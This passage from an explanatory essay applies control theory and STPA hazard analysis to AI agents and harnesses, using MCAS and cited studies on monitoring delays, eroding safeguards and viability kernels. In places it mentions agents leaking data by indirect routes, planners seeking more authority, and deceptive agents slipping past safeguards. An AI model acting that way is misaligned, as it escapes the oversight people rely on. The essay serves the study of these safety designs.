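H is uncertainty in bits, and C is the most information that can reach the regulator in the same period. If there are 16 equally likely disturbances each minute, their uncertainty is 4 bits. If the sensor can distinguish only eight cases a minute, C is 3 bits, so at least 1 bit of uncertainty remains in the result. If each disturbance needs its own response, the regulator needs better information to remove that last bit, and a stronger heater or a cleverer program can't make up for the lack of it.

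### Corrections that arrive late

A correct reading can do damage if it is out of date. Let x(t) be the deviation from the set point at step t, and let k be how strongly the regulator corrects it. A regulator that acts on the current reading produces

x(t+1) = x(t) − k·x(t) = (1 − k)·x(t)

Each step multiplies the deviation by 1 − k, so the deviation dies out if k is between 0 and 2. Now suppose that the regulator acts on the previous reading instead:

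x(t+1) = x(t) − k·x(t−1)

The deviation now dies out only if k is between 0 and 1. Suppose it changes by a constant factor r at each step. The equation then becomes r² − r + k = 0, whose two solutions multiply to k. When k is above 1/4, the solutions are complex numbers of size √k. The deviation then swings back and forth, and the swings change in size by a factor of √k per step. They shrink if k is below 1 and grow if it is above 1.

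The table shows both regulators with k = 1.2, starting from a sudden deviation of 1:

| Step | Acts on the current reading | Acts on the previous reading |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | −0.2 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.04 | −0.2 |
| 3 | −0.008 | −1.4 |
| 4 | 0.0016 | −1.16 |
| 5 | −0.0003 | 0.52 |
| 6 | 0.0001 | 1.91 |
| 9 | about 0 | −2.55 |
| 12 | about 0 | 3.33 |

The late regulator does nothing at first because its reading predates the disturbance. By step 2 it has almost removed the deviation, but its next correction responds to the deviation at step 1, so it overshoots. Both regulators have the same set point and an accurate sensor, and neither has an extreme goal.

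A gentler correction solves the problem. With k = 0.5, the late regulator's swings shrink by about 30% per step. Longer delays require gentler corrections. If readings are two steps old, k must stay below about 0.62, and if they are ten steps old, below about 0.15. But a gentle regulator also takes longer to deal with an emergency.

Delay matters for people who supervise AI agents too, though mainly because they may act after the harm is done. One danger Carlucci and colleagues identify is that a company's safety team correctly orders an agent to stop, but too late. Published descriptions of monitoring include a delay of 30 minutes, during which an agent that carries out one command every two seconds can carry out 900. The order may also have to wait for approval from someone else in the company.

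### How much the system can do

Engineers call the amount of control they give a system its authority. A system with too little authority can't cope with large disturbances, but too much makes its mistakes worse. When it is −10 °C outside, a three-kilowatt heater would keep the room at 17 °C, compared with 10 °C for the two-kilowatt one. But if the sensor reads ten degrees too low when it is 0 °C outside, the larger heater would heat the room to 27 °C, while the smaller one can't take it above 20 °C.

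An assessment has to consider repeated corrections as well as single ones. The Lion Air captain could reverse each MCAS activation, but nothing prevented another one a few seconds later. A limit on the total movement would have reduced the danger, but also some of the protection against a real stall.

The assessment also has to consider whether people can take away the system's authority. The day before the Lion Air crash, the same fault occurred on the same aircraft, and an off-duty pilot in the cockpit recognised the problem. He told the crew to use two switches that cut electrical power to the stabiliser, and they landed safely. But their captain didn't record this in the maintenance log, and the next crew never used the switches. Without that record, or any information about MCAS in their manuals and training, they didn't have what they needed to diagnose the problem.

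Doshi and colleagues propose enforcing a software agent's limits with a separate program that checks each action before the agent takes it. The program blocks some actions, such as emailing private details, and requires others, such as telling people about a changed meeting. It allows safe actions and asks the user only about doubtful ones, because people who get too many requests stop reading them.

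A list of permitted actions limits a planner only if it also rules out indirect routes to a forbidden result. For example, an agent that is not allowed to send email but is allowed to edit a shared document can still leak an appointment through the document. A planner may also look for ways to increase its authority, since having more responses available helps it regulate.

### States from which recovery is possible

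A backup procedure has to work in the conditions in which people would need it. The Lion Air pilots had a checklist for unreliable airspeed readings. One step required them to compare their instruments once the aircraft was steady, but MCAS kept it from becoming steady. The checklist also treated a reading as unreliable if it differed by more than 20 knots from the expected figure, and the captain's and first officer's readings differed from each other by only about 15 knots.

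A risk assessment must also cover whether the system can stay within its limits, because a system that is within them now may already be bound to leave them. Viability theory, a branch of mathematics that Jean-Pierre Aubin developed, concerns the states from which a regulator can stay within its limits indefinitely. The set of these states is the viability kernel.

Imagine a delivery robot that must not run out of power before it gets to its charger. At each step, it uses enough charge for one kilometre, whether it drives or waits. To find the kernel, we start with every state in which the robot still has charge or is at the charger. We then remove any state from which it will fail at the next step whatever it does, such as having one kilometre of charge left at a distance of two kilometres. That makes another state hopeless, since a robot with two kilometres of charge at a distance of three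 can only move into the state we just removed. When nothing is left to remove, the kernel contains the states in which

charge ≥ distance to the charger

A robot with three kilometres of charge left cannot reach a charger five kilometres away, even though it is still running normally. If a full battery lasts 20 kilometres, a rule to return at 20% leaves enough charge for four kilometres, so the rule is safe only if the robot never goes more than four kilometres from the charger. If a headwind could double its power consumption, the limit is two kilometres.

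Zhong and Zhu (2026), in *AI Harness*, apply this method to an AI model together with the software that controls its access to tools, which they call a harness. The model proposes an action, the harness decides what to do about it, and then something unpredictable may happen. A state survives a round of removal if

for every proposal a, there is an intervention u such that, for every disturbance d, the next state is still in the set

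The harness can't choose an intervention to suit a disturbance that hasn't happened yet. It also needs one intervention that is safe in all the situations it can't distinguish. Suppose the robot has two kilometres of charge and the charger is two kilometres away, either north or south. The robot can get there if it can detect which direction is correct, but otherwise neither direction is safe. Zhong and Zhu tested their analysis with language models and found the expected failures when they removed information about the system's state, removed checks on whether actions had worked, or restricted what the harness could do.

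They also point out that a system can remain safe by doing nothing useful. If the robot used no power while parked, it could avoid a flat battery forever by never moving. They therefore require separate proof that the system will finish its task. Both proofs hold only for the engineers' model of the world, which in this work has a finite number of states. If the engineers left headwinds out of the model, the robot can fail in a state that was proved safe.

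### Who may change the limits

The slow outer loop in Ashby's ultrastability could change how a system responds, perhaps by making it correct more gently or call for help. Letting the loop change the acceptable range, as Wang and colleagues' version does, is much riskier. If a room falls to 15 °C every night, lowering the minimum to 14 °C ends the violations, but the occupant is as cold as before.

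Wang and colleagues apply this arrangement to AI agents that lose track of their original task when they work for a long time. The fast loop reminds the agent of the task, while the slow one may rewrite the task, divide it up or ask a person. They warn that a system that mixes up the two jobs will become either too rigid or too free to change its own goals. Asking a person seems the safest option when the limits protect somebody, but it only works if that person can tell whether the limit or the regulator is at fault.

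People can also loosen limits without deciding to. Carlucci and colleagues describe how a company might grant a few exceptions to an agent's restrictions, delete alarms that have never caught anything, and keep the same number of reviewers while the agent produces more code. Each change may be reasonable, but all of them reduce safety, and together they can let the same problem through every check. This happens suddenly when the company switches to a more capable model but keeps the safeguards it designed for the old one.

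Carlucci and colleagues found that the safety frameworks AI companies publish give somebody the authority to expand an AI system's use but give nobody matching authority to cut it back, though they note that such a person may exist inside the companies. Letting the machine itself tighten limits but not loosen them would be a sensible response for a heater. But a narrower range also gives a capable planner a reason to seek more control over its surroundings, so people should approve changes to its limits in both directions.

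### Leveson's hazard analysis

The engineer Nancy Leveson developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method for finding such problems before an accident. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) explains how AI companies could use it. Older methods mostly cover failures of individual parts. STPA also covers cases where every part works as its designers intended but the whole is unsafe.

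The analysts first list the losses they want to prevent, such as deaths, and the hazards, which are states of the system that will cause a loss if outside conditions are bad enough. For an airliner, one hazard is flying with the nose too low to maintain height. The analysts then draw the control structure, which includes people and organisations as well as machines. For MCAS, the diagram would show the sensors, software, pilots, maintenance staff, Boeing and regulators, with arrows for the commands and information that pass between them.

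Next, they ask how each command could be unsafe. There are four possibilities, which for MCAS's command to lower the nose would include:

- MCAS doesn't give the command when the aircraft is about to stall.
- MCAS gives the command when the angle is normal, as it did in both crashes.
- MCAS gives the command too late to prevent a stall.
- MCAS keeps giving the command after the nose is low enough.

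Finally, the analysts work out what could lead to each unsafe command. A wrong sensor reading might make MCAS lower the nose when the plane's angle is normal, and the crew might fail to stop it because they have never heard of MCAS. Each scenario suggests a requirement, such as comparing two sensors or training pilots to use the switches.

This list is easy to fill in after the crashes, so a trial at Google that Mylius describes is better evidence. Two engineers spent five months applying STPA part-time to the reliability of a service. Fixing the defects they found would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. Mylius doesn't claim that only STPA could find such defects, and other systematic methods might do as well.

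Doshi and colleagues turned STPA results into rules precise enough for a computer to check. They tested the rules on a formal model of the calendar agent, not on a working product, using a program that searched all sequences of actions up to a certain length. The program quickly found a sequence that leaked private data, but found none once the rules were added, and the agent could still reschedule meetings. The researchers chose an agent with one narrow task because they think it is hard to write precise safety requirements for a general-purpose one.

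Carlucci and colleagues combined STPA with two related methods, one for finding gaps in published plans and one for finding ways that ordinary variation in people's work could add up to a failure. They worked from public documents, so they couldn't confirm that any company has the problems they describe, and they declined to rank the problems by likelihood. They also used language models to suggest some of the scenarios. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) examines the risk in using AI for this work by applying STPA to an AI-assisted hazard-analysis tool. The hazards it identifies include a tampered description that steers the analysis and a report that goes out with errors unresolved.

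STPA can miss hazards when the controller is a capable planner, because analysts examine the commands in their diagram and the planner may find an action that isn't there. Analysts can reduce this risk by limiting the tools the planner can use, as Doshi and colleagues do, but this becomes harder as the planner's job gets broader.

### From simple controllers to advanced AI

For simple controllers, much of this is well established. The limits on k follow from the equations, and engineers can measure how a heater or an aircraft responds. A false reading can make a regulator do harm, and a regulator at full power can't correct any further. Viability kernels are exact when the model of the system is exact.

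Applying these ideas to advanced AI is mostly extrapolation. A language model that drifts from its task may resemble a room drifting from its set point, but nobody has found an equation that describes the model's drift as reliably as the one for the room. Wang and colleagues offer the comparison as a guide for research and design. STPA has a long record in industries such as aviation, but its uses on AI are recent and have mainly produced lists of possible hazards. Carlucci and colleagues note that one of their methods assumes nobody is trying to defeat the safeguards, so it may miss what a deceptive agent would do.

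A more capable system could also be safer in some respects. It might notice that two sensors disagree, work out which is wrong and ask for help, none of which MCAS could do. Whether it would do so depends on its objective and training, and these are what the classic framing examines. The two approaches look for different things:

| | Classic framing | Regulator framing |
|---|---|---|
| What designers specify | An objective that ranks outcomes correctly | Variables, limits, sensors, authority, and who may change them |
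| What they fear | Extreme pursuit of a flawed objective, including seeking power | Wrong limits, false readings, late or excessive corrections, and states with no way back |
| What they watch for | Deception, resistance to shutdown, and gaining unneeded resources | Conflicting sensors, growing swings, long periods at full power, and limits that keep widening |
| What they test | Whether the system pursues the intended goal in new situations and when it thinks nobody is watching | Whether it copes with broken sensors, delays, lost power and long runs |

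A risk assessment for the heater needs only the right-hand column. An assessment for a planner that regulates a power grid needs both columns, because the planner pursues a regulator's objective the way an optimiser would. Even with both columns, the assessment would cover only one system, and many systems that are each safe alone can cause harm together.

### What capability thresholds leave out

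The leading AI companies already assess risk in a way that doesn't depend on whether a model maximises anything. Mylius describes their safety frameworks as "if-then" commitments, under which the company will take certain protective measures if a model reaches a certain capability. Carlucci and colleagues drew on Anthropic's, OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks for their 2026 analysis. A model that could help someone carry out a devastating attack would cross such a threshold even if it only followed instructions.

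These thresholds are useful because people can apply them without first settling what goals a model has. But they measure what a model can do, and much of the danger from a regulating system depends on what people connect it to. MCAS would have fallen far below a capability threshold. It was dangerous because it relied on a faulty sensor, it controlled the stabiliser, and the pilots didn't know about it. Capability thresholds also don't show whether somebody chose the wrong set point or whether an operator would have time to intervene.

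The companies' frameworks and other published documents cover more than thresholds. In them, Carlucci and colleagues found fairly detailed accounts of monitoring, access controls and code review, but much less about who keeps the rules up to date or who can pause a system. They want regulators to require regular figures on how well the safeguards are working, such as the time between an alert and an intervention, the amount of AI-written code per reviewer, and the number and age of exceptions to the rules. Since some of these figures could help an attacker, they suggest publishing summaries and giving the full data to an auditor in confidence. For a grid controller, similar figures would include how often it was at the limit of its power, how long operators took to override it, and how often someone widened an acceptable range.
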